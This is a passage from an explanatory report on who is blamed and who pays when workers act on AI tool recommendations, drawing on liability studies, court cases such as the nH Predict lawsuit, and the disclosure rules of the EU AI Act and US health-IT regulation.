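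Other studies looked at people with little or no control. In seven experiments with 2,668 people, *Not in Control, but Liable?* compared occupants of driverless cars with passengers in an ordinary taxi after identical injuries to a pedestrian. Neither group could control the car, but participants held the driverless-car occupants more responsible. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people blame such drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably avoid. These judgements come from scenarios about cars, so they may not apply to inspectors or nurses, whom the public might expect either to know better or to have less say.

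In medicine, Tom Lawton and colleagues make a related argument in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* (2024). If an AI system recommends a treatment and a doctor only checks that it seems sensible, the doctor may still be legally liable for the result, despite having little practical control over how the recommendation arose. Lawton and colleagues add that this may worsen the distress clinicians already feel after a patient is harmed.

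A doctor can use a blood test responsibly without knowing its chemistry, but needs to know how often it is wrong and when to repeat it. The same standard could apply to an AI tool, which would answer the complaint that doctors do not understand the model's inner workings. But doctors can meet this standard only if the hospital gives them the error figures and enough time to look for other evidence.

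Another reply is that patients need someone to check the recommendation, and doctors would have less reason to check it if they bore no responsibility. Accountability reduced automation bias in one of the flight experiments described above, but that does not justify blaming doctors for errors that no reasonable check would have found.

The hospital or its insurer may also end up paying, depending on legal rules covered in the next section. Even then, the doctor may face a complaint, an inquiry or a damaged career, so a doctor can be a crumple zone without being a liability sink.

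### Targets for staying close to the tool: nH Predict

The American company naviHealth has been accused of pressuring staff to agree with its tool nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care, for example in a nursing home after a hospital stay. The health insurance group UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020. In November 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported, from internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the tool's estimate in 2022, and within 1% in 2023.

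Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota that month, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. Their claims and the court's findings are easy to confuse:

| | Position |
|---|---|
| The families allege | UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors' judgement to end payment for care, and disciplined or dismissed staff who departed from its estimates |
| UnitedHealth replies | The tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions, which follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan |
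| The court decided in February 2025 | The claims that UnitedHealth broke its contract and its duty of good faith could go ahead, but federal Medicare law barred the others |

The judge let the contract claims proceed partly because the plan documents described clinical staff and physicians as making the decisions. At this stage of a case, an American judge assumes the allegations are true and considers only whether they would amount to a valid claim. The judge therefore did not decide whether the targets existed or whether anyone lost a job over them.

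The families also allege that the tool has a 90% error rate, because more than 90% of appeals against its refusals succeeded. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to do so, so the success rate of appeals does not show how often the tool is wrong. It does suggest that the company's own review failed to catch some refusals that could not be justified on appeal.

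If STAT's account of the targets is right, staff had very little room for judgement. In an earlier article, STAT described a patient for whom the tool predicted 16.6 days of care. One per cent of that is about four hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff could hardly extend a stay by one night. If it applied to the average across patients, extending one patient's stay by three days would mean cutting a total of three days from other patients' stays.

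UnitedHealth's reply and STAT's report could both be true. A physician could sign every refusal while the staff who prepared the case worked to a target. The physician would have formal authority, but might see a file that already matched the tool's output. The staff, who would know the patient best, would also have the strongest reason not to disagree with the tool.

Douer and Meyer's measure could help test such a claim. Close agreement with an estimate proves little on its own, because the estimates may be accurate. But if the staff's share fell when the target tightened from 3% to 1%, while the tool and the patients stayed the same, the target would be the most likely cause. An investigator would need the estimates, the actual stays and the dates of the targets, all of which a company probably has on record.

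A railway that wants inspectors to use their own judgement should not set a target for agreement with the tool or penalise overrides merely because they are frequent. It could instead judge overrides by what crews find when they check a sample of them. In the earlier example, inspectors rejected 82% of all flags, and a manager who saw only that figure might have told them to stop overriding the tool, but about 98% of the rejections were correct.

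## Who is blamed and who pays after an error

Suppose a train derails on a cracked rail after an inspector dismissed the tool's flag. About 98% of the flags that inspectors dismissed were false alarms, but people will now ask about this dismissal and judge it by different standards, with different consequences.

| Who judges | What they ask | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers, colleagues and the press | Who seems to be at fault? | Lost trust and reputation |
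| The employer | Did the inspector work as a competent colleague would have? | Retraining, a warning or dismissal |
| A professional body, if the job has one | Is this person fit to practise? | Conditions, suspension or removal |
| A civil court | Who broke a legal duty and so caused the harm? | Compensation |

The answers can differ. For example, the railway might pay the whole claim and still dismiss the inspector.

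### Whom people hold responsible

A worker's reputation can suffer even if the tool catches the mistake in time. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people to play a student planning a course schedule with an adviser. In half the versions, the student chose an invalid course and the adviser did not notice at first. The adviser then found the mistake by checking a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, or received an automatic warning from the AI. Every version ended with a valid schedule.

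After a mistake, participants trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use that adviser again. They did not trust the AI more for catching the mistake, and how the mistake came to light made no significant difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that people still hold the human responsible, but they inferred this from trust ratings and did not ask participants about responsibility. The study had about 26 people per version, so it could also have missed a small protective effect.

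Business leaders disagree about who is responsible when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, makes a serious error. The Wharton business school's *2026 AI Adoption Report* draws on a survey of 1,416 leaders and employees of American companies, and more than 1,000 business leaders answered this question. About a quarter chose the employee using the agent, another quarter chose that employee's manager, and a similar share chose the company's risk team, according to Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* About 10% chose the supplier and about 10% were unsure. Jeremy Korst, who co-led the study, said senior leaders most often replied that they had never thought about it, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*

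The three popular answers can all be right. At the railway, the inspector could be responsible for the check, the manager for the workload and the risk team for approving the tool. But unless the railway assigns these responsibilities before an accident, each party can blame the other two.

Leaders may also overestimate how well they have prepared the employee. In the same survey, 78% of leaders thought employees received adequate AI training, but only 56% of entry- and mid-level employees agreed (Business Wire, *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth*, 2026). Workers seem even less sure than managers about who is responsible. In a survey by the software company Asana, 39% of workers said that nobody was responsible when an AI agent failed, or that they did not know who was (Startups Magazine).

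### Discipline by employers and professional bodies

Many hospitals and transport companies follow an approach called just culture, which treats honest mistakes differently from recklessness so that staff will report errors. In its substitution test, which the psychologist James Reason popularised, managers ask whether other competent workers in the same position would have done the same thing.

The railway could actually run this test by showing the image to ten other inspectors, with the tool's flag and the usual 21 seconds to decide. If six of them also dismiss the flag, the fault probably lies in the image, the workload or the training. The railway should mix the image in with ordinary ones, because inspectors who know that a train derailed on this rail will look much more carefully.

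They may also think the crack was obvious all along, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once someone has pointed out an abnormality on an X-ray, jurors can see it too and find it hard to excuse the radiologist who missed it. A tool's flag points out an abnormality in the same way. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep a permanent record of the AI's findings on the image.

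Professional bodies mostly hold the person who makes the decision responsible. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license doctors in the United States, advised that doctors are ultimately responsible for how they use AI and should be able to explain why following a recommendation met the standard of care. In Britain, the General Medical Council also expects doctors to take responsibility for their decisions when they use AI. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, argues that liability should fall on those best placed to know a system's risks and prevent the harm. This would make the supplier liable when only the supplier knows the error rate.

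English courts have already referred lawyers to their regulator over AI errors. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), 18 of the 45 cases that a solicitor cited did not exist. His client had used AI for the research, and the solicitor had not checked it. The High Court referred him to his regulator and told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures to prevent such errors. The solicitor could have looked up every case in a legal database, but a track inspector has no database that shows whether a rail the model did not flag is cracked.

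### Negligence and the standard of care

Most claims against a worker or an employer are for negligence. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, explain that a patient in the United States or Germany generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury.

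A breach means falling below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent person would have done in the same circumstances with the knowledge and resources available. A wrong decision is therefore not automatically negligent. In England, a doctor usually has a defence if a responsible body of other doctors would have done the same, provided their view is logically defensible.

Some American courts compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

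B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Opening all 9,415 unflagged images at 40 seconds each would take about 105 hours and cost the railway about £3,100 in wages. Inspectors would recognise about seven of the ten missed cracks. If each of those seven had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a £5 million derailment, the expected saving would be 7 × 0.001 × £5 million, or £35,000. On these made-up figures, it would be negligent not to open the images, and the railway would be the negligent party because it decides which images inspectors see.

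The standard of care also changes as tools improve. In 1932 Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A court could one day hold a railway liable for refusing to use a good crack-finding tool.

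### Four outcomes for a cracked rail

For a cracked rail, the tool can be right or wrong and the inspector can follow or override it.

| Tool's output | Inspector follows it | Inspector overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Right: it flags the rail | A crew repairs the rail | The crack stays, and the record contains a warning |
| Wrong: it passes the rail | The crack stays, and the record contains no warning | The inspector reports the crack and a crew repairs it |

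A derailment can follow in only two of the four cases. If the inspector overrode a correct flag, the passengers' lawyers will ask why. "I compared it with last month's image and the mark had not changed" is a much better answer than "most flags are wrong", although both may be true.

If the inspector followed the tool when it wrongly passed the rail, liability depends first on whether the inspector had to open that image. If the railway showed inspectors only flagged images, the claim would be against the railway or the supplier. If the inspector should have opened a tunnel image and skipped it, English courts would normally still require the passengers to show that opening it would more likely than not have made a difference. An inspector who looks properly recognises 70% of the cracks that the tool misses, which is enough to meet that standard. If the figure were 40%, the claim could fail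 even though the inspector had been careless.

When the tool flags a sound rail, a lawsuit over a derailment is unlikely. If the inspector follows the flag, the railway wastes a crew's visit; otherwise it loses nothing. A false alarm can do more harm in medicine, because it can lead to unnecessary surgery or drugs.

### How mock jurors judged a radiologist

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how people judge the two harmful cases in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* They asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a made-up lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer.

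Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI. In the others, the AI had either also missed the abnormality or found it, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate. The table shows the share who sided with the patient. The "about 33%" comes from Brown University (2025), and the other figures come from AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology.

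| Case | AI missed it too | AI found it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Brain bleed, with the AI's error rate | about 33% | 48.8% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but jurors judged the radiologist much more harshly when the AI had flagged the bleed. Some of this extra harshness is reasonable, because a flag gives the radiologist a reason to look again.

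Jurors who read that the AI had found the bleed learned its false discovery rate, the share of its positive results that are wrong, which was 50%. Those who read that the AI had also missed the bleed learned its false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong. The railway tool has a false discovery rate of 85% and a false omission rate of about 0.1%.

Both figures helped the radiologist. A high false discovery rate makes a flag look less important, and a low false omission rate makes the scan look unusually hard. So the figures a railway gives its inspectors before an accident could also help defend them afterwards.

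Jurors could easily misread these figures, though. On the railway's line, a tool that never flagged anything would have a false omission rate of only 1%, and jurors who heard that might be impressed that it agreed with the inspector. A false discovery rate of 50% is also a poor excuse for ignoring a flag, since half of the flagged patients really do have a bleed.

Unlike real jurors, these participants read a short description and did not hear witnesses or decide together. Many claims also settle without a trial. But Brian Sheppard, a law professor on the research team, points out in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that hospitals can use such results when deciding whether to settle.

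In a second experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the team asked 282 people about another missed brain bleed. Nearly 75% thought a radiologist who read the scan once, with the AI's result, had failed in the duty of care. The share fell to 53% for a radiologist who read it twice, first without the AI and then with it. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein suggested this double reading as a possible safeguard.

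Reading a scan both before and after seeing the AI's answer may protect the radiologist from blame more than it helps the patient. In Agudo and colleagues' experiments, people who judged a case before they saw the AI's wrong answer did not make better final decisions. A hospital that adopts double reading should therefore check whether it helps radiologists find more bleeds, as well as whether it makes the hospital easier to defend.

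### Accepting or rejecting a treatment recommendation

A doctor can harm a patient either by following a tool's treatment recommendation or by overriding it. Legal scholars feared that doctors would avoid unusual recommendations from AI, because courts tend to favour standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with 2,000 American adults, and Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the test in the United States and Germany. American juries decide whether a doctor was negligent, while German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The repeat study therefore included 248 German doctors, along with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults.

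Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | American adults | German adults | German doctors |
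|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepts | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejects | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepts | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejects | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the German doctors' third rating, but its other statistics fit 6.07.)

All three groups thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting it received similar ratings. Tacconelli and colleagues call these ratings equivalent, but they had set a wide margin in advance, counting any difference of up to half a standard deviation as equivalent. Among the Americans, that was about 0.8 points, more than the 0.7-point difference between accepting and rejecting standard advice.

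In the two middle rows of the table, the patient received a nonstandard dose. American adults and German doctors considered that dose more reasonable when the AI had recommended it than when the doctor had chosen it against the AI's advice. German adults' ratings did not differ significantly. An AI recommendation can therefore give a doctor some protection when the treatment is unusual. But even the lowest rating was above the middle of the scale, and the study measured how reasonable people found the dose, not who they thought should pay.

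### Why the employer usually pays

An injured passenger will normally sue the railway, because employers are liable for harm that their staff negligently cause in the course of their work. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, and it applies even if the employer did nothing wrong. In England, NHS hospitals pay such claims for their employed staff through a state scheme. Similarly, the city of Detroit paid the $300,000 to Robert Williams in the wrongful arrest case described earlier. American doctors who work for themselves are more exposed to personal liability, and usually carry their own insurance.

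The employer can also be negligent itself, for example if it gives inspectors too little time or keeps the tunnel figures from them. This may be a passenger's stronger claim when the inspector did everything the job allowed.

An employer cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software. In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that it was not responsible for wrong information its website's chatbot had given a passenger about bereavement fares. Collard (2026), in *AI acts like an employee*, reports that the tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible. The passenger had dealt only with the chatbot, so no employee was in a position to take the blame. When an employee is in that position, as at the railway, they can become a moral crumple zone even if the company pays the claim.

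### When the supplier is liable

Under product liability, an injured person can claim from the maker of a defective product. American law recognises three main kinds of defect: a fault in manufacture, an unsafe design and a failure to warn. Failure to warn is the most relevant to a stated error rate. If the supplier knew that its tool missed 40% of cracks in tunnels but told the railway only that it finds 90% of cracks, the passengers could argue that the supplier failed to warn. If the supplier told the railway but the railway did not tell the inspectors, the blame would shift to the railway.

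Such claims have been hard to win against software companies, partly because courts often treated software as a service. In healthcare, courts have seemed reluctant to hold AI developers liable, according to *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, an article on the UK and Ireland.

The European Union has changed its rules. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. Several of the new rules would matter after a derailment:

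- The passenger has to prove that the tool was defective and caused the injury, but does not have to prove that the supplier was careless.
- A court can order the supplier to disclose evidence. If the supplier refuses, the court presumes that the tool was defective.
- The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the injury, if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the passenger shows that it is likely.
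- The supplier's liability to the passenger does not fall because somebody else, such as the inspector, also made a mistake.
- The supplier cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the passenger.

A missed crack does not prove that the tool is defective. Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect a tool with a published miss rate of 10% to find every crack. The passenger would have a better case if the supplier had advertised a 90% detection rate for all track. The directive also covers only harm to individuals, so the railway could not use it to recover the cost of a wrecked train.

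The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people who have to prove fault, for example by letting courts presume in some cases that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims over AI therefore still depend on each country's own law.

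Britain has kept the older rules in its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which leave it uncertain whether software supplied on its own is a product. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, began reviewing the Act in 2025.

American courts have recently let some claims against suppliers go ahead. *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) concerned a driver who was using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to supervise. He looked down for his phone and hit a parked car, killing a woman. A Florida jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could sue the supplier of applicant-screening software for discrimination, on the theory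 that the supplier had acted as the employers' agent. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminated.

### Contracts that move the cost

The supplier and the railway can agree in advance which of them will pay for a claim. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that one large AI provider's new terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. In IT Brew's *Who’s accountable when there’s an AI disaster?* (2025), a software executive warns that suppliers may also ask for an indemnity, a promise to repay another party's losses, and advises companies to negotiate.

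Suppose a court awards passengers £5 million and finds the railway 60% responsible and the supplier 40%. The passengers can often claim the whole sum from either of them, and the two then settle up between themselves.

| Contract | Railway pays | Supplier pays |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing about it | £3 million | £2 million |
| Caps the supplier's share at £200,000 | £4.8 million | £200,000 |
| Railway indemnifies the supplier | £5 million | Nothing |

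The passengers did not sign the contract, so they receive £5 million in all three cases. But the contract affects how much each company gains by preventing the next accident. A supplier that never pays has less reason to fix the misses in tunnels. Suppliers can reply that the railway chose the threshold, the cameras and the number of inspectors. A contract could make the supplier pay for errors that its tests should have revealed, and the railway pay for errors that result from its settings and staffing.

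In October 2026, US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that would expose both the builders and the business users of AI agents to civil and criminal liability if the agents hack something, according to Dickinson Wright. The bill is aimed at systems that act by themselves, so it would do little for a passenger injured after an inspector's decision.

### How expected blame affects the next decision

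Fear of blame can make workers agree with a tool, as described earlier, and a simple formula shows when. Suppose a nurse has to decide whether to follow an alert and thinks only about blame. Let p be the chance, in her view, that the alert is right. If she overrides it, she risks being blamed for rejecting good advice. If she follows it, she risks being blamed for acting on bad advice. She will follow it if:

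p × blame for a wrong override > (1 − p) × blame for wrongly following

If she expects equal blame for wrongly following an alert and for wrongly overriding one, she follows the alert when she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be right. If she expects three times as much blame for a wrong override, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ (3 + 1), or 25%, so she would follow an alert that she thought had only a 30% chance of being right.

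This can be good for patients. If missing sepsis really does three times as much harm as treating someone who does not have it, her fear leads her to the right decision. Her fear does damage when the blame is out of proportion to the harm.

The mock-juror results suggest that the fear would push radiologists to report whatever the AI flags. In the brain-bleed case, 72.9% of jurors sided against a radiologist who contradicted a correct flag, compared with 50.0% when the AI missed the bleed too. Telling jurors the AI's error rates narrowed this gap from 23 points to about 15. In the chemotherapy study, the pressure to agree appeared only when the AI recommended standard care.

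Fear of liability is common among clinicians. In a survey of breast-imaging specialists cited by *Radiologist burnout*, over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* combined four surveys and estimated that 38% of clinicians worry about accountability when AI contributes to a wrong diagnosis, although the individual surveys ranged from 12% to 85%. These surveys do not show that clinicians follow a tool against their own judgement because they fear a lawsuit. To test this, researchers would have to vary the expected penalties and observe how clinicians respond to wrong advice.

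An employer can reduce the fear without waiting for that evidence. The railway could promise its inspectors this in writing:

> If you did the required checks and honestly recorded what you saw, we will not discipline you because the decision turned out to be wrong, whether you followed the tool or overrode it. If you tell your manager that you did not have time for the checks, we will treat that as a workload problem. If someone sues you over a decision made at work, we will pay your legal costs and any compensation.

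The promise covers both kinds of error equally, so inspectors gain no protection by agreeing with the tool. It does not cover an inspector who skipped the checks despite having time for them, or who invented a record. It cannot bind a court or a professional body, but a written record of the checks would help the inspector there too. Inspectors will probably judge the promise by what happens to the first colleague who overrides a correct flag.

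## What suppliers and employers must disclose and assign

Inspectors can do the required checks well only if they know where the tool fails. The crack-finding tool, for example, misses 8 of the 20 cracks in tunnels. Someone has to measure that miss rate, the railway has to know it, and the inspector has to see it before opening a tunnel image. Any of these steps can fail. The main AI laws focus on what the supplier tells the employer, and leave the employer much more freedom to decide what to tell the worker.

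### From the supplier to the employer

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on the suppliers and users of "high-risk" systems, which can affect people's safety or rights. The Act calls suppliers "providers" and the organisations that use the systems "deployers". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the Act's wording after the July 2026 changes.

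Article 13 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to provide clear, correct and complete instructions for use. These must give the level of accuracy the employer can expect and any known circumstances that could change it, such as wet rails. Article 15 also requires the instructions to state the accuracy levels and the relevant accuracy metrics.

Neither article specifies which measure to use. A supplier might therefore declare that a crack-finding tool is 95% accurate without disclosing that most of its flags are false alarms. A regulator could object that such instructions are incomplete, but nobody has tested this yet. Article 15 tells the European Commission to encourage common methods of measurement, which may settle the question. Until then, a buyer should ask for separate figures on false alarms and misses, at a stated threshold, and still run its own trial.

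If the supplier later has reason to think the tool breaks the Act's requirements, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool and inform the employers who use it (Article 20).

Under Article 25, an employer also takes on the supplier's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. Retraining the model on the employer's own images could count as a substantial modification if the supplier had not planned for it and it affected compliance. Article 13 allows the supplier to list planned changes in the instructions, so an employer that expects to change the threshold should ask the supplier to include the range it wants.

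### From the employer to the worker

Article 14 covers human oversight. The supplier must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as appropriate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse an output
- stop the system safely

The Act mentions automation bias but does not set a test for whether the design limits it. A supplier could add a paragraph about it to the manual, but that may not be enough, since general warnings about AI errors have had mixed results. Counting how many of the tool's errors the overseers catch would be a better test.

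The rules are stricter for systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider this disproportionate. Article 26 also forbids police to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a match from a search of recorded images. Detroit accepted a similar rule after the arrest of Robert Williams.

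The rest of Article 26 requires employers to follow the instructions for use of any high-risk system and monitor how it performs. If they have reason to think the system endangers people even when staff follow the instructions, they must stop using it and inform the supplier and the authorities. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

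It is unclear how far "support" extends. A railway that gives inspectors 21 seconds for an image that takes 40 to check has arguably not supported them, but the Act does not mention time. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that human oversight can become "procedural theater" if reviewers are present but have no practical chance to scrutinise the output. He recommends testing whether people still detect the system's failures after repeated use. An employer could use such a test to show that its support was adequate.

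Article 26 also requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives, before using a high-risk system at work, that the workers will be "subject to" it. Employers do not have to tell them how often the system is wrong. A worker evaluated by software is clearly subject to it, but it is debatable whether an inspector who uses a tool is.

Article 4 imposes the broadest duty because it applies whether or not the system is high-risk. It originally required employers and suppliers to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skills to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the change to the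 burden on companies, particularly smaller ones.

The old wording did not mention error rates either, so the change may matter less than it seems. An employer could probably have met that wording's requirements with a general course on AI. Doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken such a course, and wrong recommendations still misled them.

### Which duties apply now

Of these articles, only Article 4 applies in October 2026, and it has done so since 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Some products follow a different route.

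| Tool | Legal route | Main duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency-call screening, police face searches | The Act's list of high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnostic software that needs outside approval as a medical device | Product covered by the Act and medical-device law | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety component in machinery | Machinery law, which the Commission must amend | By 2 August 2028 |
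| AI safety component in an aircraft | Aviation rules, which must take the Act's technical requirements into account | No single date |
| Crack detection on railway track | Probably rail and workplace safety law only | No date under the Act |

A supplier that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting these duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A diagnostic tool that first went on sale in July 2028 could still be on sale in 2035 without the accuracy figures the Act requires. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption spares suppliers from redoing paperwork for existing products, but it also gives them a reason to put off major improvements.

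The crack-finding tool shows how a safety tool can fall outside the AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity, but not railways. Rail equipment has its own European safety law, and most of the Act does not apply directly to products covered by that law.

In any case, the Act would not normally bind a railway that uses the tool only in Britain. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires British employers to give staff the information and training they need to work safely, and to protect others, such as passengers, as far as is reasonably practicable. A regulator could argue that these duties cover the tunnel figures, but the 1974 Act does not mention them, so the railway should write the disclosures it needs into its contract with the supplier.

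### Medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices. In 2016 Congress exempted certain decision-support software. One condition is that health professionals must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for the exemption, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), so a tool that reads X-rays is still regulated as a device.

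A doctor can review the basis for a program's recommendation without learning how often the program is wrong. Suppose it recommends an antibiotic and shows the test results and medical guideline behind that recommendation. The doctor can check the reasoning for this patient but still not know that the program is wrong for one in ten patients with kidney disease.

The FDA interprets the exemption in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced the 2022 version on 6 January. According to Covington, critics had complained that the old version added conditions not in the law and held back innovation. *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the FDA will now ease enforcement for some software that recommends only one diagnosis or treatment. This may suit busy doctors, but a single recommendation gives them no alternatives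 to compare. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the FDA did not ask for public comment first and that the guidance does not specifically mention AI.

Another federal rule, HTI-1, goes further towards informing the worker. It comes from the health department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), which certifies patient-record software. Developers do not have to include predictive tools in certified software, but if they do, they must give users enough information about the tools' performance to judge them, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They must also describe each tool's intended uses, unsuitable uses, and training and test data. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) gives the deadline as the end of 2024. Certification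 is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to National Law Review.

The information must be in plain language, and the developer can display it directly or put it behind a link. A nurse with a sepsis alert on the screen may never open that link. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 of 25 employees at a technology company said they never or rarely clicked on the sources beneath an AI search tool's answers. The survey was tiny, and checking a source differs from looking up an error rate, but a hospital should not assume that staff read linked information.

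ONC now wants to remove these requirements, which it calls the AI "model card". The new rule, HTI-5, was still a proposal in late August 2026, according to ONC's page *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists the date of the final rule as the change's effective date. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the agency cites a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

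The hospital's data team could use the model card to decide whether to buy a tool, where to set the threshold and what to tell nurses, although the card may bring little benefit at the bedside if few clinicians open the link. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the model card to a nutrition label. The comparison fits because a hospital kitchen that cooks for patients with diabetes needs the figures, even though most shoppers do not read every label.

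### Aviation

Aviation regulators have long controlled what the manufacturer must tell the pilot, because their approval covers the flight manual and the cockpit warnings. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applied this approach to machine learning in a 2024 concept paper. Developers should monitor whether the system is operating in conditions it was designed for, warn the user in time to act if it is not, and cover how to respond to the warning in user training. For a track inspector, the equivalent warning would be the "Not assessed" message described earlier.

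The concept paper is non-binding guidance. Under the July 2026 changes, future EU aviation rules on AI safety components must take into account the AI Act's requirements on accuracy, instructions and oversight design. The clause does not mention the employer's duties in Article 26, so airlines' duties to their pilots will still depend mainly on aviation law.

### Where the figure can stop

| Rule | Must an error figure exist? | Must it reach the worker? |
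|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Yes, but the supplier chooses the measure | No, only the employer |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Not separately | The design must help overseers understand the tool's limits |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | No | Not expressly, though overseers need training |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | No | No, general AI literacy is enough |
| US exemption for decision-support software | Not as part of the condition on reviewing the basis | No, but professionals must be able to review the basis |
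| US health-IT rule (HTI-1) | Yes, for predictive tools that developers supply | Yes, though a link is enough |
| EASA concept paper | Yes, as evidence for the regulator | Warnings should, but the paper is not binding |

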